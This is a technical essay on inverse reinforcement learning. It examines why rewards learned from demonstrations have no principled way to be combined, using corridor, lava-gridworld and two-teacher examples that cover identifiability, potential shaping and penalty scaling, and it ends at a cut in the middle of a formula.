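# Why Inverse Reinforcement Learning Provides No Principled Way to Compose Learned Rewards

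## Learned rewards and what it means to combine them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from behaviour. A person demonstrates a task, and the method searches for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or to each action in a state, under which the demonstration is roughly the best thing to do. A robot can then use that reward to plan in places where nobody has demonstrated anything. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, and IRL has long been used outside the laboratory. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, describes a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters. Its builders fitted it to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

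Many tasks have parts. Someone might teach a household robot to recharge itself on Monday and to keep off wet floors on Tuesday, and expect it to do both on Wednesday. IRL turns each lesson into a reward function, but it is much less clear how to combine the two functions. One could add them, or take the smaller or the larger of their values. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) write that traditional IRL "provides no principled mechanism for composing the resulting rewards". Whether they are right depends on what IRL recovers and on what "composing" and "principled" mean.

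### A robot in a corridor

IRL works inside a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where the next state depends only on the present state and action. Here is a small one. A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, and a charging dock at the right-hand end. At each step the robot moves left or right, and a left move from cell 1 bumps the wall and leaves it where it was. Entering the dock ends the episode, which makes the dock a goal state. Every move has a reward of −1. (The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, has an exercise with much the same reward.)

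A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times its size. With γ = 0.9, the best the robot can do from cell 3 is −1. From cell 2 it is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and from cell 1 it is −2.71. These numbers are the values V(s) of the three states. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In cell 2, going right has a Q of −1.9 and going left has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × (−2.71) = −3.44, so the robot should go right. In general

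Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E averages over chance. Anyone who knows the reward and how the world moves can solve these two lines, the Bellman equations, and read off the behaviour.

### From behaviour back to a reward

IRL infers a reward from behavior, but different rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose an operator repeatedly drives the robot straight to the dock from every cell. A reward of −1 per move explains this. So does a reward of +1 only for entering the dock, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, because all paths then tie for best. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses the zero reward to illustrate this ambiguity, since it makes every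 possible demonstration optimal.

For plain imitation, the ambiguity does little harm. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as moves made or time spent on wet floor, and the learner finds a policy whose expected discounted feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The gap in reward between learner and expert is then the dot product of the weights and the gap in totals, so it can't exceed ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less, including the true one. Gammelli and colleagues present this argument, which underlies apprenticeship learning, as a reason to match the totals instead of searching for the true weights. But the guarantee covers only one expert at a time. A robot that pursues two learned rewards together will generally match neither expert's totals, and then it matters a great deal which of the many fitting rewards the method returned.

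A second ambiguity concerns behaviour, since many policies tie or nearly tie under a given reward, and real demonstrators take detours. The method therefore needs a model of the demonstrator that gives every possible behaviour a probability. This model is usually chosen by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random distribution among those that agree with the observed averages. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) justifies the principle with a game in which an adversary may pick the true distribution from those consistent with the data. In this game, the maximum entropy choice minimises the expected log loss, which is the penalty for having given a low probability to what then happens.

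In maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, the observed averages are the expert's feature totals. The most random distribution over trajectories τ (sequences of states and actions) that matches them has the form

p(τ) ∝ exp(w · f(τ))

where f(τ) holds the feature totals of the trajectory. The weights w start out as mere multipliers that enforce the match, and the method then reads w · f(τ) as the trajectory's reward. Fitting is a loop: compute the totals that the current weights predict, raise the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of, lower the others, repeat. Gammelli and colleagues describe the outcome as a distribution over reward functions, but their equations define one over trajectories. The entropy principle selects a model of how the demonstrator behaves. It doesn't single out the demonstrator's true reward.

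This first version has a problem with chance events. In a random world, the formula gains a factor for the probability of each transition, and the resulting model overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator chooses once between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that yields +2 or −2 at even odds. The gamble's trajectories have a total weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² ≈ 3.76, against 1 for the sure reward. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator gambles 79 percent of the time and wins 98 percent of those gambles. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia attribute it to a predicted policy that depends on states the agent has not reached yet, and note that in a gridworld with wind such a model would fail to predict that an agent corrects its course after a slip.

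Maximum causal entropy IRL, from 2010, fixes this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* splits the entropy of a whole trajectory into the randomness of the world's transitions and the randomness of the agent's actions given what it has seen so far. The newer method maximises only the second part, called the causal entropy. In the gamble, its prediction drops to 50 percent because both options have the same expected reward.

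### Soft optimality

The policy that comes out of causal entropy has a compact form, and most attempts to compose learned rewards build on it:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a) / α)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and α is the temperature, which sets how random the agent is. The only change from the Bellman equations is that V is now a "soft" maximum. It is close to the largest Q when one action's Q is much larger than the others, and exceeds it by α log n when n actions tie. The agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, so the soft Q-function counts future entropy as well as future reward. In the corridor, the robot in cell 2 goes right 68 percent of the time at α = 1 and 99.8 percent of the time at α = 0.25.

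Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In their models the agent optimises exactly, but its behaviour looks random because an observer can't see all its reasons for each choice. Rawat and Rust show that the entropy term equals the expected contribution of these hidden reasons, and they doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. On the economists' reading, a learned reward leaves out something the demonstrator cared about.

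Soft optimality rules out the zero reward. Under that reward, the robot could earn only entropy, and reaching the dock would stop it earning more. In cell 3 it would therefore turn left more often than right, which the operator's straight runs contradict. Many other rewards still fit, including log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. With α = 1, this reward makes every V zero and the equations return π, so the fit is perfect even though the reward only restates the behaviour. The size of a learned reward is also ambiguous. The nearly faultless robot at α = 0.25 behaves exactly like one with α = 1 and a reward of −4 per move, so a method that fixes α at 1 will return rewards of larger magnitude for a more consistent demonstrator, regardless of the task's importance.

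### What "combine" can mean

Now suppose there is a parcel in cell 1 and the robot starts in cell 2. There are two tasks, fetching the parcel and reaching the dock, and at least six requests that involve both.

- Conjunction: fetch the parcel and dock. This takes four moves, one to the left and three to the right.
- Disjunction: fetch the parcel or dock. One move to the left is enough.
- Negation: dock without ever touching the parcel.
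- Weighted trade-off: dock, and fetch the parcel if it is worth the delay. The detour costs 3.44 in discounted moves against 1.9 for the direct route, so the parcel has to be worth more than 1.54.
- Conditional: if the robot picks up the parcel, it must dock afterwards. Leaving the parcel alone also satisfies this.
- Ordered: fetch the parcel first, dock second.

Only the trade-off needs an exchange rate between the tasks. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define the other combinations over whole trajectories. They treat a task as a set of acceptable trajectories, with a reward of 1 for a trajectory in the set and 0 for any other. "And" is then the minimum of the two tasks' rewards, "or" is the maximum, and "A triggers B" is the maximum of 1 − A and B.

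Applying the same operations to ordinary rewards, state by state, fails. Let one reward be 1 for each move that ends in cell 1, and the other be 1 for the move into the dock. No move ends in both places, so the minimum of the two rewards is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. The sum fails too. A robot that walks to cell 1 and keeps bumping the wall collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while docking gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the robot never docks. Part of the problem is that the rewards depend only on the robot's cell, not on whether it already has the parcel. To do both tasks, the robot must go left from cell 2 before it has the parcel and right from the same cell afterwards.

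### What would count as principled

Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, then at the University of California, Berkeley, made this complaint repeatedly. The 2019 paper with Seshia uses the same sentence word for word. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) repeats it almost unchanged and adds two more complaints: that traditional IRL requires knowing in advance which parts of the history matter, and that a small change in the workspace, such as a moved goal, can change the task that a fixed reward encodes.

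None of the three papers proves the claim or defines "principled". The claim appears as a remark in their surveys of related work. The short case made for it in 2017 is that combining rewards is "an ad-hoc procedure" for many classes of reward, that a weighted sum leads to very different behaviour depending on the scales and the discount factor, and that even one learned reward can be brittle, as a small gridworld with lava shows. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also concede that composition by soft optimality exists. They object that it handles only a strict "and" or a strict "or", and that it only bounds how far the agent falls short of optimising both rewards, so an agent may still walk into the lava. The claim therefore concerns only what standard IRL supplies, and it leaves open that an added assumption or a different output could provide a principled way to combine rewards.

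Still, the objections imply a standard with three parts. First, the operation should be defined on what the data determine, so if two rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well, swapping one for the other must not change the combined behaviour. The objection about scales is that weighted sums fail this test. Second, the result should have a stated meaning, so that someone can tell which behaviour the combined reward specifies before running it. Third, there should be a guarantee about what the agent will do, for instance that it enters the lava with at most some known probability. All three are necessary, since even an operation that ignores its inputs and always returns zero passes the first test.

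Engineers often get a robot to behave well by adding up hand-written rewards, watching what it does and adjusting the weights, so one could object that holding learned rewards to a stricter standard asks too much. But the adjusting adds information that was not in the demonstrations, because it relies on somebody's judgement of the combined behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that a similar fix, retuning the discount factor, goes against the spirit of learning the task automatically. That seems a fair description of IRL's aim, though it doesn't give engineers a reason to stop tuning.

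### Two separate problems

Once the composite reward is chosen, we still need to find a policy for it. This is easy in the corridor, where a computer can solve three cells for any reward instantly, but much harder in larger worlds. According to Rawat and Rust, each sweep of the simplest solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot described by ten variables with ten levels each has ten billion states. Function approximation with neural networks makes such problems manageable, but training is still slow enough that people want to avoid repeating it for every new combination of old tasks.

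Researchers are therefore interested in zero-shot composition, which means obtaining a policy for a composite task from tasks already solved, with no further learning in the environment. For example, averaging the Q-functions of two solved tasks gives a policy immediately. We can determine mathematically whether that policy is optimal for the averaged reward, but it is a separate question whether the averaged reward expresses what anyone meant by "do both". Saving computation doesn't help answer that second question, which is the only one left for a planner with enough compute to retrain from scratch.

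## The lava gridworld that prompted the claim

The complaint about composing rewards comes with a small example, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use to open their 2017 paper. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid and senses the colour of the tile under it. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry it off. Its task has two parts:

- Reach any yellow tile without ever touching a red one.
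- After stepping on a blue tile, step on a brown one before going to a yellow one.

The robot already knows the first part, and a human operator teaches it the second with five demonstrations. Later papers kept the example. In *L*LM* (2024), the grid is 8 by 8 and the robot sometimes slips. A demonstrator who slips into the water detours to a drying tile before recharging, which reveals the second rule that the task's written instructions omit.

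### Three complaints about rewards

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues raise three objections to using ordinary reward functions for this task: the functions have no memory, there is no known way to combine them, and they stop working when the map changes.

This is the same memory problem as in the corridor, where the robot's cell didn't show whether it had the parcel. Here the colour of a tile doesn't show whether the robot is wet. A yellow tile should give a reward only if the robot is dry, but the reward function can give it just one number. Adjusting the rewards on other tiles doesn't help. A penalty on blue tiles gives the robot a reason to stay out of the water but no reason to dry off once it has fallen in, and a reward on brown tiles attracts dry robots too.

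A designer who knows the rule can fix this by adding two bits to the state, one for "wet" and one for "has recharged while wet". On an 8-by-8 grid, this turns 64 states into 256. In IRL nobody knows the rule yet, so the safe choice would be to keep the whole history in the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that the number of states then grows exponentially. With four actions per step, there are more than a million action sequences of length ten.

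The natural way to combine rewards would be to learn one for each part of the task and add them. The objection about scales and discounting is directed at this sum, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that people are notoriously bad at foreseeing when a numerical reward will have unintended consequences. However, they don't work through an example of such a sum. The only objection they illustrate with a learned reward is the one about changes to the map.

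### One charger fewer

This illustration leaves out the water and drying tiles, so the task is only to recharge and avoid lava. Maximum entropy IRL, run on the demonstrations, assigns a reward to each type of tile. A robot that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, with a discount factor of 0.69, avoids the lava and recharges. The charging tile in the top left corner is then deleted, while the reward and discount factor stay the same. A safe route to another charger still exists, but the best route under the learned reward now takes a shortcut through the lava.

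Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Specifications from Demonstrations*, that the steep discount factor of 0.69 is equivalent to a 31 percent chance that the episode ends at each step. (The thesis's first chapter mistakenly gives this chance as 69 percent.) A robot would then have only a 5 percent chance of getting through eight steps, so it has good reason to hurry.

The test seems fair, since a learned reward is meant for use in new places and removing one charger is a small change to the environment. But it is a single example with a single discount factor, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that other discount factors would avoid the failure.

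The illustration also doesn't test composition, because it involves only one reward, learned all at once for one task. The paper's main experiment replaces rewards with sets of acceptable trajectories, and even there it combines a requirement that the programmers wrote by hand with one that the robot learned. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues never learn two rewards separately, combine them and observe a failure. Their case against combining rewards rests on their argument about scale and discounting, which is worth checking with numbers.

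### How large the penalty must be

"Recharge and avoid lava" combines two tasks, so we can treat its reward as the sum of +10 for recharging, which ends the episode, and −p for each step onto lava. The number p sets the relative scale of the two rewards. The discount factor stays at 0.69.

Suppose that a route through the lava touches it at step 2 and reaches the charger at step 3. Its value is

10 × 0.69³ − p × 0.69² ≈ 3.29 − 0.476p

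A safe route that reaches the charger at step n is worth 10 × 0.69^n. The robot prefers the safe route when

p > 10 × (0.69 − 0.69^(n−2))

Now take two maps that differ only in the length of the safe route, and a penalty of 5.

| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the safe route | 4 steps | 8 steps |
| Value of the safe route | 2.27 | 0.51 |
| Value of the lava route when p = 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
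| What the robot does when p = 5 | takes the safe route | walks through lava |
| Penalty needed for safety | more than 2.1 | more than 5.8 |

The same sum is therefore safe on one map and unsafe on the other. On both maps, the operator wanted the robot to recharge and never touch lava, but the sum makes touching lava acceptable whenever it saves enough time.

A reward can therefore fit the demonstrations on one map and fail on another. A perfectly rational demonstrator who takes the four-step route on the first map shows only that p is above 2.1. Penalties of 3, 5 and 50 explain the demonstration equally well, but a penalty of 3 or 5 sends the robot through the lava on the second map.

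Changing the discount factor only changes which maps the penalty fails on. At 0.95, the two thresholds fall to about 0.5 and 2.1, so a penalty of 5 is safe on both maps, but it fails again once the safe route takes 18 steps. The scale of the other reward matters just as much, since both thresholds double if recharging is worth 20 instead of 10. Vazquez-Chanlatte adds in his thesis that the problem can arise without changing the map, because two models of the same workspace may divide time differently, and a path can then look relatively shorter in one model than in the other.

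### A very large penalty

Making the penalty so large that no shortcut is worth taking fixes the failure above. As the safe route gets longer, the threshold rises towards 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 but never passes it, because the robot has to touch the lava at least one step before it recharges. A penalty of 7 is therefore enough on every map where moves are deterministic and a safe route exists.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for deterministic worlds where failure is permanent and the agent starts somewhere from which it can avoid failure forever. In such worlds, some finite penalty always makes the optimal behaviour both safe and at least as good as any other safe behaviour, and any larger penalty does the same. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the dynamics, the other rewards and the discount factor, and it is often impossible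 to compute. In practice, a huge penalty can also make learning numerically unstable or discourage exploration, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient one to work best. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods did better than algorithms designed for constraints. Both theory and experience therefore support using large penalties, at least in worlds with little randomness.

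Maximum entropy IRL might even produce a large lava penalty by itself. If no demonstration touches lava, each pass of the fitting loop lowers the weight on lava, because the model always predicts a little contact. The weight never converges, so the size of the learned penalty depends on when the loop is stopped.

The guarantee weakens if the robot is soft-optimal, because it then gives every action some probability. At temperature 1, an agent choosing between two actions whose soft Q-values differ by 5 takes the worse one 0.7 percent of the time, and a difference of 10 reduces this to about 0.005 percent. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that with an entropy term, a large enough penalty brings the agent arbitrarily close to safety, but exact safety requires removing the term.

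Randomness in the world adds another problem. Suppose the eight-step route on the second map runs past some lava, and the robot slips into it at step 2 with probability q. If it slips, it climbs out and still recharges at step 8. The route is now worth about 0.51 − 0.476qp. The robot can also stay where it is, which is worth 0 and carries no risk.

With q at 2 percent, any penalty between about 5.9 and 54 makes the robot take the careful route. Above 54, it never leaves its tile, so a designer who sets the penalty to 1,000 out of caution gets a robot that never recharges.

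With q at 20 percent, no penalty makes the robot take the careful route. It takes the shortcut through the lava if the penalty is below 6.9 and stays put if it is above 6.9. The careful route is the only option that ever achieves what the operator asked for, and it does so 80 percent of the time. But the charger is so far away that discounting leaves the robot little reason to accept any risk to reach it. If staying put were risky too, a large enough penalty would make the robot minimise its contact with lava and consider the charger only to break ties.

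A reward that keeps the robot at home doesn't explain the demonstration, because the operator accepts the 2 percent risk by driving past the lava to demonstrate the task. Staying at home might still be defensible if lava destroys the robot, since that risk is perhaps too much to take for a recharge.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which no penalty works, for a different reason. An agent wants to reach a goal without entering a bad state. The direct action always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The careful action usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state, but sometimes it leads to another bad state where the agent stays forever. The careful action is better for this purpose because the direct one never succeeds.

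With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose the careful action if the probability of slipping is 0.1, but no penalty does so if the probability is 0.3. A stuck agent is penalized at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 penalties. A 30 percent chance of getting stuck therefore means 1.5 penalties on average, while the direct action incurs exactly one, so raising the penalty makes the careful action even worse by comparison. Littman and colleagues get around this by adding memory, so that the agent is penalized only for its first contact with a bad state. In their example, a penalty above about 0.34 would then be enough. Memory wouldn't help the robot with the 20 percent slip, which is penalized only once anyway.

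In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how hard it is to find a workable penalty in practice, using a simulated arena from video game development. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99 percent of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination.

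With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties produced agents that met it. With the marker and the lava together, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did well at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Penalties that were too low had no effect, and penalties that were too high distracted the agent from its goal. A finer search might have found more combinations that work, and some of the failures may be due to imperfect training instead of the penalties. Still, people chose these penalties for a single map and could test every one, while a reward learned from demonstrations has to work on maps that nobody has tested.

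Roy and colleagues propose that the designer set an acceptable rate for each behaviour, such as being on lava in at most 1 percent of steps. During training, the algorithm raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the rate and lowers it otherwise. In the gridworld, this could produce a different penalty for each map, as the calculation above requires. But the agent has to train again on every new map, and someone has to choose the rate. Standard IRL doesn't provide the rate, because it returns a fixed set of weights.

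## Two teachers: which combinations the demonstrations determine

The penalty for lava was hard to set even though a single operator taught the whole task. If two people teach one task each, someone also has to decide how many units of one learned reward equal one unit of the other. An example with a single decision shows how much of this the demonstrations determine.

Suppose a robot must choose whether to wait beside the charger (action 1), beside the kitchen door (action 2), or in the hallway between them (action 3). Ana teaches it to stay close to the charger (task 1), and Ben teaches it to stay close to the kitchen (task 2). Assume that a unit of true reward matters equally in both tasks, so a robot that serves both should maximise the sum of the two rewards.

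| | Charger | Kitchen | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward for task 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| True reward for task 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| True sum | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The hallway is neither teacher's first choice, but it has the highest sum. Can IRL determine this from Ana's and Ben's behaviour?

### Teachers who never make mistakes

If both teachers always choose their best action, Ana always parks at the charger and Ben always parks at the kitchen. All we can learn about the hallway is that each teacher likes another spot better. Rewards of (2, 0, 0.1) and (0, 2, 0.1) explain the demonstrations just as well as the true rewards, and their sum, (2, 2, 0.2), makes the hallway the worst choice.

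The demonstrations don't restrict the sum at all. For any three numbers (x, y, z), task 1 could have the reward (K, −K, 0) and task 2 the reward (x − K, y + K, z). These add up to (x, y, z), and if K is large enough, Ana still prefers the charger and Ben still prefers the kitchen. The demonstrations would restrict the sum if both teachers preferred the same action, because that action would also have the highest total reward.

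Adding more steps to the task doesn't resolve the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any assignment of values to states, there is a reward under which the optimal actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions achieve less. Every such reward fits the behavior of a perfectly optimal teacher.

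Skalse and colleagues give a general rule for when such ambiguity does no harm. Data are sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result. By this rule, the demonstrations are sufficient for finding Ana's best action but not for finding the best action for Ana and Ben together.

### Teachers who sometimes make mistakes

Mistakes make the teachers more informative because their frequency shows how much reward a teacher loses by making them. If Ana is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, she parks at the charger 57 percent of the time, in the hallway 35 percent and at the kitchen 8 percent. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities equals the difference in reward divided by the temperature. The difference in reward between the charger and the hallway is therefore log(0.574/0.348) = 0.5, which matches Ana's rewards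 of 2 and 1.5.

A soft-optimal teacher therefore reveals the reward divided by the temperature, plus an unknown constant. If Ben's temperature is also 1, the learned rewards add up to (2, 2, 3) plus a constant, and the robot correctly waits in the hallway.

Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when people compare pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrating. A judge who never errs reveals only which of two pieces is better, but if the judge errs more often when the pieces are close in value, a learner that knows how the errors depend on the gap can also infer how much better it is.

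Now suppose that Ben finds the joystick awkward and has a temperature of 4. He parks at the charger 24 percent of the time, at the kitchen 40 percent and in the hallway 35 percent. A method that fixes the temperature at 1 for both teachers learns (0, 0.5, 0.375) for task 2, and the learned sum is

(2, 0, 1.5) + (0, 0.5, 0.375) = (2, 0.5, 1.875)

The robot now waits at the charger because Ben's trouble with the joystick has cut the weight of his task to a quarter. In this example, the robot chooses the hallway only if neither teacher's temperature is more than three times the other's.

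Ben's clumsiness is no evidence that the kitchen is unimportant, so it doesn't justify giving his task less weight. Statisticians rightly give noisier measurements less weight when combining several measurements of the same quantity, but Ana and Ben teach different tasks.

A better defence is that Ben would behave exactly the same if he had a steady hand, with a temperature of 1, and the kitchen mattered little to him, with true rewards of (0, 0.5, 0.375). In that case, the charger would be the right answer. However many of Ben's choices the robot observes, it can't tell which of these explanations is true.

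Even with known temperatures, learning the sum can take a lot of data. If Ana's temperature were 0.1, she would park in the hallway about once in 150 demonstrations. A good compromise is often an action that neither teacher prefers, so skilled teachers rarely demonstrate it. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and list the effect of finite data as an open problem.

### Minimum and maximum

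The unknown constant doesn't change how the sum ranks the three places, because it adds the same amount to each total. But it can change the ranking under "and" and "or" if they mean the smaller and the larger of the two rewards.

With the true rewards, the minimum is (0, 0, 1.5), so the robot parks in the hallway. Subtracting 3 from the reward for task 2 gives (−3, −1, −1.5) and does not change Ben's behaviour. Each value is now below the corresponding reward for task 1, so the minimum is the shifted reward for task 2, and the robot parks at the kitchen. Adding 3 instead makes the minimum equal to the reward for task 1, and the robot parks at the charger.

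The maximum has the same problem. With the true rewards it is (2, 2, 1.5), a tie between the charger and the kitchen. After the subtraction it is (2, 0, 1.5), and only the charger is left. An engineer who computes "Ana's task and Ben's task" in this way may get Ana's task alone or Ben's task alone, depending on a constant that the learning algorithm picked arbitrarily. (An exact "or" does exist for tasks that share every reward except those at their goal states.)

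### Tasks with many steps

In longer tasks, the unknown constant turns into one unknown number per state. Rearranging the equations for soft optimality gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

The demonstrations determine the policy π but not the value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any function v, there is a reward with v as its soft value function and π as its soft-optimal policy.

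The main step of the proof is to substitute this reward into the formula for the soft maximum. The terms with γ cancel, leaving v(s) + α log Σₐ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and the soft maximum equals v(s).

Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy fixes only n(k − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The corridor with three cells and two moves has six rewards, and the policy leaves three of them free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this type of result from finite tables to general state and action spaces. The demonstrations determine the reward up to the same freedom, except in situations the agent has zero probability of reaching.

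Any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy differ by potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. States that end the episode must have a potential of zero, because no later step subtracts it.

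Because of that last condition, adding a constant to the reward can change the robot's behavior, which it didn't do in the parking example. If we add 2 to every reward in the corridor, each move earns +1 instead of −1, and the robot avoids the dock so that it can keep moving and collecting reward. Demonstrations of docking rule out this reward, so they do determine the constant in the corridor. Demonstrations don't determine the constant in a task that never ends, and a constant learned there can do harm if the robot later uses the reward in a task that ends.

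Weighted sums survive shaping. If Φ₁ shapes the reward for task 1 and Φ₂ shapes the reward for task 2, the weighted sum changes by

γ · (w₁Φ₁(s′) + w₂Φ₂(s′)) − (w₁Φ₁(s) + w₂Φ₂(s))

which is again potential shaping, with the potential w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂. The best policy for the sum stays the same, so an engineer doesn't need to find the true rewards. The reward

w₁α₁ log π₁(a|s) + w₂α₂ log π₂(a|s)

leads to the same behaviour as the true weighted sum, and it contains only the two teachers' policies, their temperatures and the chosen weights.

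This works under three conditions. First, both teachers and the robot must have the same dynamics, that is, the same probabilities of reaching each next state. Second, they must have the same discount factor. A shaping term with discount γ₁ doesn't fully cancel under discount γ, and leaves (γ₁ − γ)Φ₁(s′), an undemonstrated reward for visiting certain states. Third, the engineer must know the teachers' temperatures, or at least their ratio. If the method wrongly assumes a temperature of 1 for both, the effective weights are w₁/α₁ and w₂/α₂, as happened to Ben.

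In a parallel from economics, Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the data, while others depend on which reward the analyst picks. The behaviour predicted from a weighted sum of learned rewards in an unchanged world is of the first kind if the temperatures are known. The weighted sum therefore meets the requirement that the data determine the combined behaviour, but the lava calculations showed that it does not meet the requirement for a safety guarantee.

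### When the world changes

If the teacher in the corridor almost never errs, one reward that fits the teacher's behavior gives 0 for every move to the right and −0.73, −1.54 and −1.71 for a move to the left from cells 1, 2 and 3. Each number is how much the move loses compared with the best one. This reward differs from the true reward of −1 per move only by potential shaping.

With the dock now at the left end and the wall on the right, the robot turns round and docks under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, it drives right to the wall and keeps bumping into it, because that reward penalizes every move to the left but not the bumping. Adding another reward to the shaped one doesn't remove this fault.

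Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain why in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The shaping term includes the potential of the state that a move used to lead to, so the shaping terms no longer cancel when the same move leads somewhere else. If the reward depends explicitly on the next state, the robot can recompute the shaping term for the new destination, and shaping stays harmless. But this form of reward has another ambiguity.

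Suppose a robot drives along a strip of lava and slips into it 20 percent of the time. Three different reward functions give this move the same average reward of −2.

| | If the robot stays dry | If it slips into lava | Average at 20% slips | Average at 60% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | −10 | −2 | −6 |
| Reward B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Reward C | −5 | +10 | −2 | +4 |

A teacher who chooses by expected reward behaves identically under all three. Skalse and colleagues call a change from one to another S′-redistribution, which is any change in how the reward depends on the next state S′ that leaves the expected reward of every action in every state the same. They prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping, and no further.

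Weighted sums also remain equivalent under S′-redistribution as long as the dynamics stay the same, because averaging is linear. But on a wetter floor, where the robot slips 60 percent of the time, the three rewards are no longer equivalent, and a robot with reward C seeks out the lava.

The problem isn't limited to these three. To make the new average equal any number L, one needs a reward x for staying dry and y for slipping such that

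0.8x + 0.2y = −2 and 0.4x + 0.6y = L

These two equations have a solution for every L. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, any expected value can be obtained under the new dynamics by some reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly. No method can then guarantee good behaviour there from the demonstrations alone, for one task or for a sum of several.

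This is a worst case, and nothing in particular would lead an actual learning algorithm to return reward C. Defining rewards only on states and actions formally removes the ambiguity but doesn't help, because it amounts to choosing reward B, under which slipping into lava is no worse than staying dry.

A more promising restriction is to require the same two reward values, one for lava and one for dry floor, everywhere on the map. If the teacher passes lava in places with different chances of slipping, the demonstrations can then separate the two values. This depends on the restriction, so it helps only if the teacher's reward actually has that form.

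### Ways to narrow down the reward

Demonstrations from a second environment can reveal shaping, since shaping terms that cancel in one environment may not cancel in another. Cao and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, demonstrations of the same reward with two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for two environments. Each environment has its own unknown value function, so there are 2n unknowns for n states. Each value function gives a formula for the reward, and setting the two formulas equal for every state and action gives a set of linear equations. These equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their matrix has rank 2n − 1. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping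 and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of potentials. The reward remains ambiguous if some non-trivial shaping in one environment equals some shaping in the other.

Ana and Ben would therefore each have to teach in at least two buildings. That is a lot to ask, but it may be reasonable if a wrong reward would do serious harm.

Fu and colleagues need only one environment, because they restrict the form of the reward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier to tell the teacher's moves from the robot's, and trains the robot to make this difficult. The classifier's score for a move from s to s′ has the form

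g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

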